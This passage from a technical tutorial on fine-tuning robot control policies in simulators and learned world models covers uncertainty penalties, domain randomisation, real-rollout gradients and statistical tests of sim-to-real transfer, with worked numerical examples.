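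The penalised return never exceeds the real return if the reward is correct and, at every simulated step, the penalty λu is at least as large as the effect of the prediction error on the discounted value of the next state. Under these conditions, if fine-tuning raises the penalised return above the pretrained policy's real return, the new policy must be better in reality. However, u is not a calibrated estimate of the error. In Singh's audit of the ANYmal simulator, matching disagreement to the actual error required different multipliers for short and long predictions.

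Disagreement between models also can't reveal an error they all share. The swimming robot's real drag at speed v is v², but its simulator uses cv. Suppose several models, each fitted to a noisy recording at speed 1, have values of c that average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. At speed 6, they predict that drag uses 36 units of power, with a standard deviation of only 1.8, but the real figure is 216. Subtracting one standard deviation from the predicted return lowers the best simulated speed only from 6 to 5.7, where the real return is −118. The engineer would have to subtract 40 standard deviations to lower it to 2, the best real speed, and couldn't work out that number from the spread of the models.

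If λ is too large, the policy may avoid the task altogether. In this invented example, ending the episode scores 0, and the other rows show the reward per step after the penalty.

| Behaviour | Reward | Disagreement | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Standing still | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Ending the episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

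With a penalty weight of λ = 1, walking scores highest. At λ = 2, standing still and ending the episode score equally, and both score higher than walking. At λ = 3, the best policy ends the episode at once. Singh's policies showed both failures. Before fine-tuning, an engineer can run the pretrained policy in the simulator with the penalty included and check that it clearly outscores standing still and stopping early. This check sets an upper limit on λ but doesn't show whether a value below that limit is strong enough.

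### Scoring predictions against recordings

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced disagreement with a network trained to recognise bad predictions. Its world model generates eight video frames for each short run of actions, and the policy, which takes camera images and a written instruction, trains on these frames. The reinforcement-learning method passes no gradients through the world model.

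To train the scoring network, the researchers ran the world model on recorded actions and compared its video with the recorded one. They combined four measures (visual similarity, depth, motion and image quality) into a score H between 0 for a faithful prediction and 1 for a bad one. During fine-tuning, the network estimates H without a recording, and the reward R becomes

(1 − αH) · R.

Suppose one run has a reward of R = 0.9 and a poor score of H = 0.6, while another has R = 0.7 and H = 0.1. With a penalised reward of R(1 − αH), the first run still scores higher at α = 0.3 (0.74 against 0.68) but lower at α = 1 (0.36 against 0.63). If R is never negative and α is at most 1, the penalised reward can't fall below zero, so the policy doesn't gain the incentive to end an episode that a subtracted penalty can create. However, the training method then subtracts the group's average reward from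 each run's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every run in the group has the same H, the penalty scales all their rewards equally, and the division cancels it.

The scoring network learns from actual outcomes, so it can detect some errors that several world models would share, at least for actions similar to the recorded ones. On 50 clips labelled by people, its AUROC was 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Image quality alone scored 0.31, so a sharp picture did not indicate an accurate prediction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their four measures may miss some kinds of error.

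The effect on the policy depended on α. In simulation, after 200 training steps, α = 0.3 raised the success rate from 69.2 to 77.2 per cent on one set of tasks and from 49.6 to 52.2 per cent on another. On a third set, α = 0.3 lowered the success rate from 64.0 to 61.6 per cent, while α = 1 raised it to 66.2 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to more severe prediction errors in the third set.

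They also tested two tasks on a real G1 robot. The policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials after fine-tuning with the penalty, 29 after fine-tuning with the method they had extended, and 27 before fine-tuning. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### Training in many simulators

*Domain randomisation* draws new values for the simulator's uncertain constants, such as friction, mass or motor delay, for every rollout. The engineer chooses a range for each constant, and the optimiser maximises the average return over all the draws.

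Suppose a push of length t holds if the floor's friction coefficient is at least 0.4t. A push that holds earns t, while one that slips causes a fall and earns 0. The real coefficient is 0.55, so the longest safe push is 1.375.

| Friction in training | Best push in training | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in every run | 2 | 0 |
| Between 0.7 and 0.9 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Between 0.4 and 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

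The narrow range makes the policy a little more cautious, but the robot still falls because the range doesn't include the real floor's friction. The wide range prevents the fall but makes the robot somewhat slower. A policy that reads a history could regain some of that speed by estimating the friction from its first few steps and adjusting its push.

Including the real value in the range is not always enough. In the earlier example with t, suppose the simulated loss from slipping is kt², with k drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The range includes the real value, k = 1, but the average return is still 2t − 0.5t², so optimisation still gives t = 2. Averaging makes the policy more cautious only if bad draws lower the return more than good draws raise it, as they do when the robot can fall. Optimising for the worst simulator in the range would give t = 1, which is the best value in reality. But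 a single unrealistic extreme, such as a nearly frictionless floor, can then determine the whole policy.

Randomisation also needs a correct gradient. In the friction example, lengthening a push raises the return if the push holds and changes nothing if it has already slipped, so the average derivative is never negative. As in the thrown-ball example, first-order gradients miss the jump, here the sudden drop in return when the push starts to slip. With the wide range, they therefore drive t up to 2.5, where the robot falls in every simulation. To account for the drop, the optimiser needs a zeroth-order estimate or a mixture of zeroth-order and first-order estimates.

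Varying the simulator's constants doesn't add a missing effect, such as the quadratic drag on the swimming robot. An engineer can set a constant's range by fitting the constant to several separate recordings and choosing a range somewhat wider than the spread of the fitted values. If the range is very wide, the policy may come to depend on the added variation. Jakobi and colleagues found that one of their evolved controllers depended on extra noise in this way.

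### Shorter rollouts

Errors accumulate along a rollout, so a shorter rollout gives the optimiser less error to exploit. A learned critic can predict the rewards after the last simulated step, as in SHAC. Before each action, Deb and colleagues' method simulates a short rollout in a learned model from the machine's current state and passes gradients back to the parameters of a pretrained policy. The policy takes only the current state as input. On simulated benchmarks, the updates improved on strong methods for learning from fixed datasets.

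If every step earns about the same reward and γ is 0.99, a 100-step rollout supplies 63 per cent of the return and a five-step rollout only 5 per cent, with the critic supplying the rest. Shortening the rollout therefore reduces reliance on the simulator only if the critic was trained on real data, as it is in this method. SHAC's value function is trained on simulated runs, so it can contain the simulator's errors.

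Shortening the rollout also makes the critic's errors matter more, and a critic trained on recordings can be badly wrong about new behaviour. An engineer could instead lower γ, which shortens the effective horizon and so relates directly to the safe horizon described earlier. The policy then gives less weight to distant consequences, so a robot may learn a fast stride that leads to a fall a second later.

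No single rollout length suits every simulator. HumanoidNDM, for example, succeeded with 128 steps. A reasonable starting point is the longest rollout over which the simulator still reproduces recordings of the pretrained policy, though Singh's results show that accuracy on recordings doesn't prove a simulator is useful. Even with short rollouts, the policy can change a lot over many updates. In Deb and colleagues' method, the updated parameters carry over from one time step to the next, so small changes can accumulate.

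### Early stopping

Stopping early limits the total change without adding a term to the objective. In the example with t, stopping gradient ascent after the seventh update gives t = 1.04, the same result as training to convergence with an anchor of λ = 0.46. With many parameters, early stopping and the anchor are no longer equivalent. Fine-tuning moves fastest in the directions where the simulated return is steepest, so a simulator error that makes the return steep may damage the policy before the engineer stops training.

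The right moment to stop also differs between tasks. On a second simulated benchmark, Chandra and colleagues needed three million training steps for two tasks, two million for a third and one million for a fourth to improve the policies without exploitation. All four runs also used an anchor. The simulated return can't show when to stop, so the engineer has to save versions of the policy during training and test them outside the world model. Chandra and colleagues recommend this for real robots.

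### Blocking gradients through states

An optimiser can also exploit a learned model's derivatives, even where the model's predictions are fairly accurate. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from planning with camera images. Its planner adjusts both the actions and the intermediate states, and penalises any mismatch between a state and the model's prediction from the previous one. A very slight change to a state far from the goal could make the model predict that the agent would reach the goal in one step without acting.

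Their planner, GRASP, therefore treats each state as a constant when it is an input to the model, and computes gradients only for the actions. This removes information about how an early action affects later steps, so GRASP adds a loss that pulls every predicted state towards the goal. It also takes occasional ordinary gradient steps through the whole rollout. Removing these steps reduced the success rate on a block-pushing task from 59.0 to 1.6 per cent. Keeping them but no longer stopping the state gradients gave 46.6 per cent. Psenka and colleagues measured success inside the learned model, so these figures show that stopping the state gradients makes planning easier, but they are not evidence about real outcomes.

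The benefit may be smaller in policy fine-tuning, where the optimiser can change a state only through actions. Earlier results were also mixed. Cutting the gradient between states helped the driving models of Yadav and colleagues but stalled training on the quadrotor of Li, Huang and Duan. Even blocking that gradient completely leaves the derivative of the next state with respect to the action. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the remaining gradient still moves the policy towards a longer push.

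### Choosing a restraint

Restraints that miss different errors work better together than alone. An anchor to the original policy limits exploitation of errors that all the models in an ensemble share, which their disagreement doesn't reveal. An uncertainty penalty can discourage the policy from reaching unfamiliar states through a series of small action changes, which an anchor can still allow. Adding the restraints one at a time makes it easier to tell which one is limiting the policy's improvement.

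| Restraint | Errors it covers | Errors it misses | How to set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor to the frozen policy | Those that need very different actions | Those reached by small, repeated changes; rare, enormous errors | Start strong and loosen, testing outside the simulator |
| Clip around actions already tried | Overestimates by the critic for untried actions | Wrong physics in the runs that trained the critic | Tighten until early training no longer collapses |
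| Penalty for disagreement | Those caused by gaps in the data | Those that all the models share | Check that the pretrained policy outscores standing still and ending early |
| Learned score of prediction quality | Those similar to mistakes on recorded actions | Kinds of mistake that its measures leave out | Compare several strengths for each set of tasks |
| Domain randomisation | Wrong constants within the chosen range | Missing effects and values outside the range | Cover the spread of fits to separate recordings |
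| Shorter rollouts | Those that build up over many steps | Large errors in a single step; errors in the critic | Start with the length over which the simulator matches recordings |
| Early stopping | Those that appear late in training | Those that the optimiser exploits from the start | Test saved versions outside the simulator |
| Blocked state gradients | Misleading derivatives with respect to the state | Wrong effects of an action on the next state | Compare short runs with and without the block |

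## Real rollouts with the simulator's derivatives

With any of these restraints, the optimiser still maximises a simulated score. An engineer can avoid this by running the policy on the real machine and using the simulator only for derivatives. A recording of the real run gives the states the robot reached and the reward it earned. The simulator estimates how the run would have changed if one action had been slightly different, which the recording can't show.

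Control engineers have long used a similar method, *iterative learning control*, for movements that a machine repeats. They run a sequence of commands on the machine, measure the error, and use an approximate model to adjust the commands for the next run. Abbeel, Quigley and Ng (2006) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning in *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning*. They reported that a crude model and a few real trials could be enough for near-optimal performance on the real system.

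Westenbroek, Levy and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models*, give a simple version for neural-network policies. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy runs on the real machine from several starting positions, and the computer records the states and actions.
2. At every recorded state and action, the simulator gives its derivatives Â and B̂, which replace the unknown real A and B in the chain rule.
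3. A backward pass along the recorded run combines them with the derivatives of the policy and the reward, which the engineer knows exactly.
4. The optimiser averages the gradients over the runs and takes one step.

The states are recorded from real rollouts, so they can't drift from the real ones as predicted states do, but the simulator's derivatives can still be wrong.

### A cart with a stronger motor

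In the earlier cart example, the policy u = θ(1 − x) moves a cart in two steps from 0 towards a target at 1. Suppose the real cart now follows x′ = x + 1.5u, while the simulator still uses x′ = x + u.

The simulated loss is (1 − θ)⁴, so training only in the simulator ends at θ = 1, where the simulated cart reaches the target in one step. With the same θ, the real cart overshoots to 1.5, comes back too far and stops at 0.75, giving a loss of 0.0625. The best value for the real cart, θ = 0.667, gives a loss of zero.

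Now the engineer uses the real positions. The cart reaches x₁ = 1.5θ and then misses the target by (1 − 1.5θ)², so the derivative of the loss with respect to x₂ is −2(1 − 1.5θ)². The simulated derivatives are Â = 1 and B̂ = 1, which give M̂ = 1 − θ. The parameter derivatives at the real positions are P₀ = 1 and P₁ = 1 − 1.5θ. The estimated gradient is therefore

−2(1 − 1.5θ)² × [(1 − θ) + (1 − 1.5θ)] = −2(1 − 1.5θ)² (2 − 2.5θ).

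The table compares it with the true gradient and with the gradient computed entirely in the simulator. A negative gradient raises θ and a positive one lowers it.

| θ | Real loss | True gradient | Real states, simulated derivatives | Simulator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0039 | −0.094 | −0.094 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.0001 | −0.006 | −0.01 | −0.256 |
| 0.7 | 0.000006 | +0.00075 | −0.00125 | −0.108 |
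| 0.8 | 0.0016 | +0.048 | 0 | −0.032 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | +0.75 | +0.25 | 0 |

At θ = 1, the simulator alone would leave the policy unchanged. In the real run the cart stops short, so the estimated gradient lowers θ. With small steps, θ settles at 0.8, where the real loss is 0.0016, about a fortieth of its value at θ = 1.

Between 0.667 and 0.8, however, the estimate has the wrong sign. At θ = 0.7, the real cart overshoots to 1.05 and comes back to 0.9975. Raising θ would make it overshoot more and come back more, so it would stop even further short of the target. According to the simulator's derivatives, it would stop further forward. An optimiser that starts below 0.667 and takes small steps slows to a halt at 0.667, because the measured error vanishes there. A larger step or measurement noise can push the optimiser past 0.667, and it then drifts up to 0.8.

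The loss depends on where the real cart stopped, so the policy can no longer reduce it through a success that occurs only in the simulator. Wrong derivatives can still move the policy away from the best one, but in this example the damage is limited.

The damage is much worse if the simulator has the direction of an action's effect wrong. If the simulated cart moved backwards when the real one moved forwards (B̂ = −1), the estimated gradient at θ = 0.5 would be +0.22, so each update would lower θ and increase the real loss. *On the Effectiveness of Iterative Learning Control* (Vemula, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the general condition for linear systems with quadratic costs. Roughly, the method may fail to converge if the simulated effect of the commands points against the real effect.

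Under this condition, they compared the worst-case cost of iterative learning control with that of planning entirely in the wrong model. When the model's errors are small, the two bounds differ only by a constant factor. The bound for planning in the model also contains the squares of the errors, so it grows faster as the model gets worse. In simulated tests on a pendulum with the wrong mass and a quadrotor in wind, iterative learning control did much better than planning in the model when the errors were large. Both methods computed commands for a single task rather than training a neural-network policy.

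### Why long runs make derivative errors worse

The cart took only two steps, but over a long run the errors in the derivatives multiply. Suppose a small disturbance to an unstable machine grows by 10 per cent per step, but the simulator predicts 20 per cent. After 20 steps, the real disturbance is 6.7 times its original size and the simulated one is 38 times. The gradient then greatly overstates the influence of early actions, even though every state in the calculation is real.

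Westenbroek and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a feedback controller that steers the machine towards a reference path. The network shifts the reference path and adjusts how strongly the controller reacts, instead of commanding the motors directly. If the controller lowers the growth factors in the example from 1.1 and 1.2 to 0.6 and 0.7, the real and simulated disturbances both shrink to less than a thousandth of their original size after 20 steps, so their difference hardly affects the gradient.

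Their main theorem bounds the gradient's error using α, a limit on how fast disturbances grow per step, both in reality and in the simulator. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the run if α is greater than 1, but only in proportion to the length if α is less than 1. The engineer designs the controller using the simulator, but the theorem requires it to stabilise the real machine too. Westenbroek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear how to design such a controller for tasks with a lot of contact, such as handling objects.

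A test on a simulated double pendulum used a model with 70 per cent of the true masses and 90 per cent of the true arm lengths. Policies that commanded the joints directly stopped improving at a lower reward than policies that used the controller. The controller also helped when the model was exact, because it made the gradient less noisy.

### Minutes of real driving and walking

The same researchers trained two real robots to follow a figure of eight. One was a JetRacer, a one-tenth-scale car, on a course of two circles three metres across. Their model of the car had four state variables (two position coordinates, speed and heading) and left out drag, motor delay and the car's tendency to pull to one side. Training took eight rounds of 16.5 seconds, or 2.2 minutes of driving.

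Before training, the car cut inside the course. The network learned to shift the reference path outwards and to counteract the steering bias, although the model included neither drag nor bias. The effects of both appeared in the measured path, so the model only had to predict roughly how a change in steering or throttle would alter that path.

The other robot was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged machine with 18 degrees of freedom. The model treated it as a point with a heading, and the robot's existing software converted speed and turning commands into leg movements. Seven rounds of 50.9 seconds each, 5.9 minutes in total, visibly improved the robot's path.

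These are among the few tests in which the real machine supplied the states for a simulator-based gradient. The evidence consists mainly of plotted paths rather than error rates over repeated training runs. The tasks were also forgiving, because the robots could already drive or walk and a feedback controller kept them near the course. Each policy was a small network whose inputs were the current state and the robot's place in the task, so the tests don't show how the method would work for a pretrained sequence model.

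Using a simulated version of the car, the researchers scaled four of the model's constants, including drag and steering bias, up or down together. Training improved the car's performance even when the mismatch between the model and the simulated car was large.

### An accurate simulator in place of the robot

If real runs are too expensive, an accurate simulator without derivatives can supply the states, and a simpler model can supply the gradient. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* does this by correcting the simple model's state after every step:

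corrected state = accurate state + α (simple state − the same simple state, treated as a constant).

The bracket is always zero, so the corrected state equals the accurate one. In the backward pass, the accurate state and the constant have no derivative, so only α times the simple model's derivative remains. The study set α to 0.9, which reduces an action's influence to about 8 per cent after 24 steps, the length of its training windows.

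Without the correction, the simulated robot learned no useful walking. With it, training on 64 simulated robots reached a higher final reward than PPO with the same amount of data (−2.49 against −6.42), but with 1,024 robots the two methods were almost equal. The policy then controlled a real Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, which walked with several gaits without further training. The study shows this in pictures and video but gives no success rate.

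The simple model can also be learned. In *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2025) fit a network to the simulator's transitions during policy training and use it only for the backward pass. They point out that a 2015 method, SVG(∞), already used a learned model's derivatives along real runs, but that later work largely dropped the idea.

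Their comparison isolates the effect of the choice of states better than most. They trained policies with the same algorithm and the same kind of learned model, but in one version the model also predicted the states, which otherwise came from the simulator. Using the simulator's states nearly doubled the final performance on average across simulated benchmarks, with five seeds each. It also brought the gradients closer in direction to the exact ones from a differentiable simulator. A real Unitree Go2 running policies trained with the method walked on four legs and balanced on two, though the evidence is again a video.

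In both studies, the accurate simulator is still a simulator, and the policy can exploit its errors. Suppose the forward simulator moves the cart by 1.2u, the real cart moves by 1.5u, and the derivatives match the forward simulator perfectly. Fine-tuning moves θ from 0.5 to 0.833 and lowers the simulated loss from 0.0256 to zero, but the real loss is 0.0039 both before and after.

### When the learned model also predicts the states

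*SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one learned model both to predict the states and to compute the gradient. An ordinary simulator supplies the training data and the starting states, and each predicted run lasts 32 steps. The policy reads the last ten observations and learns to copy recorded human motions on a Unitree G1.

The reason is that the learned model ran more than ten times as fast as the simulator at the batch sizes they used. After three hours of training on one GPU, the policy failed on 25 of 129,514 motions in the simulator, compared with 179 for a published policy trained on 128 GPUs for a week. All of these motions were in the policy's training data, so the test doesn't measure how it handles new ones. The researchers also ran four motions on a real G1.

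This success seems to conflict with the result of Amigo and colleagues, whose policies did much worse when the model predicted the states. Several differences between the two systems could explain this. Liao and colleagues trained their model on its own eight-step predictions, while Amigo and colleagues trained theirs one step at a time. The SuperMimic reward also keeps the robot close to a recorded motion, where the model has plenty of data. No one has tested which difference matters most.

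SuperMimic also shows that a policy can exploit the training set-up rather than the physics. An earlier version of its reward penalised collisions between the robot's own body parts. Without that penalty, a policy trained with random noise in its actions could press two of them together to suppress the noise and track the motion better. Liao and colleagues could drop the penalty because their policy acts without such noise in the learned model.

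### The cost and danger of real rollouts

Every update needs new runs, because the states must come from the current policy. The amount of data required varies widely. The car needed 2.2 minutes of data, but Amigo and colleagues used up to four million simulated steps per task. At 50 steps per second, that would take a single real robot about 22 hours, not counting repairs and resets. In the quadruped study, one simulated robot learned to walk slowly from 24,000 steps, or four minutes at 100 steps per second. A real robot might fall many times in those four minutes, so starting from a competent policy reduces damage as well as training time.

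The gradient may also carry no information about falls. In the quadruped study, a fixed penalty for falling helped PPO but had no effect on the gradient method, because the derivative of a constant is zero. On real hardware, the reward therefore needs a penalty that grows smoothly as the robot nears a fall, such as one based on tilt. An automatic stop should end the run before the robot hits the floor.

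The engineer also has to measure or estimate the states at which the simulator computes its derivatives. If part of the state is hidden, as it often is for a sequence-model policy, the derivatives depend on an estimate of it. If the policy reads camera images, the backward pass also needs the derivative of each image with respect to the robot's position. Amigo and colleagues' simple learned model can't handle images, although they suggest a more elaborate one could.

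If real runs are scarce, the engineer can record one and start many short simulated runs from its states, as HumanoidNDM did. This produces far more training data per minute on the robot, but the score again comes from simulation, so the policy can exploit the simulator's errors within each short run.

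## Testing whether real behaviour improved

Only trials on the robot can show that fine-tuning improved the policy's real behaviour. These trials are slow, and a few dozen are often too few to distinguish a real gain from luck, so the engineer should plan them before training starts. Tests in a second simulator are much faster. They can help the engineer choose which version of the policy to try on the robot, and may reveal during training that the policy is exploiting errors in the first simulator.

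### Before training

Before testing the robot, the engineer decides what to measure, how many trials each policy gets, and how to choose one *checkpoint* (a saved version of the policy) for the final test. The measure should be what the owner wants, such as crossing the room within 20 seconds without a fall. Choosing the measure after seeing the results makes a false gain more likely. If an engineer compares ten unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a gain that isn't there, the chance of at least one false gain is about 40 per cent.

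In the ANYmal audit, Singh committed decision rules to version control before taking the measurements that tested them. A result counted as "not settled" unless its confidence interval cleared a stated threshold.

The number of trials matters more than engineers may expect. Suppose the robot succeeds in 24 of 40 trials before fine-tuning and in 30 of 40 afterwards, a rise from 60 to 75 per cent. The standard error of the difference is

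√(0.6 × 0.4/40 + 0.75 × 0.25/40) = 0.103,

and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The gain is therefore 15 points, with an interval from about −5 to +35. The robot may have become slightly worse or much better, so the test settles nothing. With the same success rates over 200 trials each, the interval runs from about +6 to +24, which is good evidence of a gain.

If the true success rate is 60 per cent before fine-tuning and 75 per cent after, about 150 trials of each policy give an 80 per cent chance that the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Detecting a rise from 60 to 90 per cent with the same probability would take about 30 trials of each, but detecting a rise to 65 per cent would take about 1,500.

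Even in real trials, choosing the checkpoint with the highest score tends to overstate its success rate, because high scores are partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all succeed 60 per cent of the time, the same as the pretrained policy, and each gets 40 trials. Each measured rate has a standard error of 7.7 points, and the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The best-scoring checkpoint will therefore appear to succeed about 72 per cent of the time, although fine-tuning improved nothing. The engineer can avoid this bias by measuring the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of trials, or by choosing it without using the robot.

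### During training

The engineer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and runs each in a second simulator that is not used in training. This simulator should model the doubtful physics differently, for example with another contact model or with constants fitted to other recordings. Running a policy that already works on the robot in the second simulator can help show whether that simulator is suitable. This check ranked simulators well in Singh's audit.

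In the earlier example, fine-tuning lengthened the robot's push by t, and the training simulator included only half the loss from slipping. Suppose the second simulator includes 80 per cent of the full loss.

| t | Return in training simulator | Return in second simulator | Gap | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.72 | 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
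| 1.5 | 1.88 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.00 |

The second simulator is also wrong, but its return peaks at t = 1.25, where the real return is still 0.94. A widening gap between the two simulators' returns is a warning that the policy may be exploiting errors in the first, though ordinary transfer loss can also widen the gap. A constant gap may only mean that one simulator is harder than the other. The engineer has a stronger reason to stop if the second return falls over several checkpoints while the first keeps rising.

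Each simulated return is the real return plus that simulator's error, so

gap = E₁ − E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the training simulator and the second simulator. Any error that the two share cancels out. If the second simulator also left out half the loss from slipping, the gap would be zero throughout while the real return fell to nothing.

### Agents that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) measured how well a simulator predicts which policies work best on a real robot. The simulator was Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator that had hosted a public competition that year. The robot was given the distance and direction to a point and had to drive there. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

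The researchers trained nine recurrent policies from scratch with a version of PPO, each for 500 million steps, and tested them on hardware. The policies differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used in training. They were sequence models, but no gradients passed through the simulator.

The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three layouts and scanned each layout to make a simulated copy. Each policy drove five routes per layout, three times each, in the simulated copy and again in the real room on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute. At six minutes per run, testing two policies with 150 real runs each would take 30 hours.

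Kadian and colleagues summarised the match with the *sim-versus-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC). With sᵢ and rᵢ as the simulated and real scores of policy i, and s̄ and r̄ as their averages, it is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²].

A value of 1 means real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The researchers computed this value for success rate and for SPL, a score that also rewards short paths.

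With the competition's settings, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely. One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated agent that hit a wall slid along it, and the simulator counted only the straight-line distance between the start and end of the slide, even if that line passed through the wall. The policies learned to take shortcuts this way, but the real robot stopped when its bump sensor touched something.

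The researchers then tried the simulator with and without sliding and at eleven levels of motion noise. The best match came with no sliding and no noise.

| Measure | Competition settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Two policies estimated depth from a colour camera, but only one had been trained with sliding. It had the higher SPL in the simulator under the competition settings (0.80 against 0.75) but the lower SPL on the robot (0.58 against 0.66). When both were tested in the simulator without sliding, their ranking matched the one on the robot (0.44 against 0.58).

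The improved correlation coefficients would probably be lower for new policies, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies and real runs. Even without this selection, a correlation of 0.844 over nine policies has a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.97. The results also don't show how much harm training with sliding did. Among the policies that used only colour images, the one trained with sliding had the best real SPL, but it was also the only one of them trained without motion noise.

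### How a second simulator loses its value

Kadian and colleagues note that MINOS and DeepMind Lab, like Habitat, let agents slide by default, and that sliding was common in other simulators, including Gibson and AI2-THOR. An engineer who checked a Habitat policy in one of these could have seen two high scores and concluded that the shortcut would work in the real world. The engineer therefore has to compare the simulators' assumptions that matter for the task, because different developers may have made the same ones. A world model trained on data from the first simulator will also tend to reproduce that simulator's errors.

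A second simulator with different errors also stops being an independent test once the engineer uses it to choose checkpoints. Choosing the highest score favours policies whose scores in the second simulator are too high, just as training favours policies whose scores in the first are too high. An engineer who tries ten anchor strengths, saves 50 checkpoints for each and keeps the highest-scoring of the 500 has searched for a high score in the second simulator, even though no gradient passed through it. The chosen policy may be good, but its score in the second simulator is no longer unbiased evidence that it is.

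*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) includes such a score. It trained policies in seven world models, tested them in a separate simulator and reported the best success rate reached within the training budget. This measures how much improvement a world model can support, but probably overstates what an engineer would get from a checkpoint chosen in advance. The benchmark also includes a test on a real robot, which had to lift a bottle. Average progress through the stages of the task rose from 10 per cent to 25 per cent after training in one world model, and to 30 per cent after training in another.

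The engineer can reserve a third simulator, or a set of unused floors and objects, for a single test after choosing the checkpoint. If the result prompts more tuning, that simulator or set can no longer provide an independent test either.

### How well recent simulators predict real success

Several studies from 2026 report strong agreement between simulated and real success rates. The Pearson correlation was 0.98 for six policies in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, 0.96 for picking up objects in *MolmoSpaces*, 0.91 for four types of policy in *WorldComposer* and 0.88 for 18 policies in *PlayWorld*. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* used 90 matched real sessions per policy, but its world model received actions that each policy had already chosen, so the policy could not react to the model's mistakes.

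*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) did let policies react to simulated outcomes. A video model predicted what four cameras would see after each action, and people judged whether the eight-second videos showed success. The study compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot and used more than 1,600 real trials in total. The video model ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. It also made errors when simulating contact. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

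These researchers also report the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which gives more weight to serious ranking mistakes. For each policy, they find the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 60, 50 and 30 per cent, and simulated rates of 60, 70 and 20 per cent. The simulator misorders only the first two, whose real rates differ by 0.1, so the MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.067.

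*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) found weaker agreement when it compared three existing simulators on the same tasks, using five policies that take camera images and a written instruction. The average rank correlation with real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one perfectly when the wording of instructions changed, but had no correlation with it when lighting or image quality changed. The real rankings were uncertain too, because each policy had only five real trials per task and type of change.

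Adapting the policies to REALM with a few simulated demonstrations raised the average rank correlation to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator was less accurate than with none at identifying which changes caused the policies to fail, probably because the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks.

A high correlation can also hide mistakes that matter when choosing a checkpoint. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies in two world models, with an ordinary simulator standing in for reality. The weaker world model had a correlation of 0.91. But three policies with actual success rates of 79, 82 and 85 per cent scored 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7 in that model, so the best of the three scored lowest.

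Fine-tuning changes the policy's behaviour, and a world model's errors can grow with that change. *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to a policy that had supplied some of the world model's training data. The model greatly overestimated the noisy versions' returns, although it still ranked them correctly. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline world model often showed a successful grasp when the grasp failed in the reference simulator, which inflated the scores of weak policies. If a world model is accurate for the pretrained policy but overestimates the fine-tuned policy's returns, comparing the two policies in it will show a gain that doesn't exist.

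None of these correlations was measured on policies fine-tuned by gradients through the simulator that scored them. Many of the policies learned from demonstrations, so they had no opportunity to exploit that simulator. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends testing whether an optimiser can exploit a world model, and warns that a model that ranks policies well may still be unsafe to train in. SIMPLER, which was built to predict real results, may be an example, because *World-Gymnast* (2026) judged training policies in it with reinforcement learning to be less suitable for real-world use.

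### A test with many simulators and no real trials

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to test whether a policy has adapted too closely to the simulators that trained it. The method, called SPOTA, requires a simulator whose uncertain constants, such as friction and mass, come from a known distribution. It works as follows:

1. A candidate policy trains in a set of simulators with randomly drawn constants.
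2. The algorithm draws several new sets of simulators. For each set, it starts from the candidate and trains a reference policy there.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy in the reference policy's simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise.
4. It averages the differences in return. If an upper limit on this average is too high, it starts again with more simulators.

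The average in the last step is the *estimated optimality gap*:

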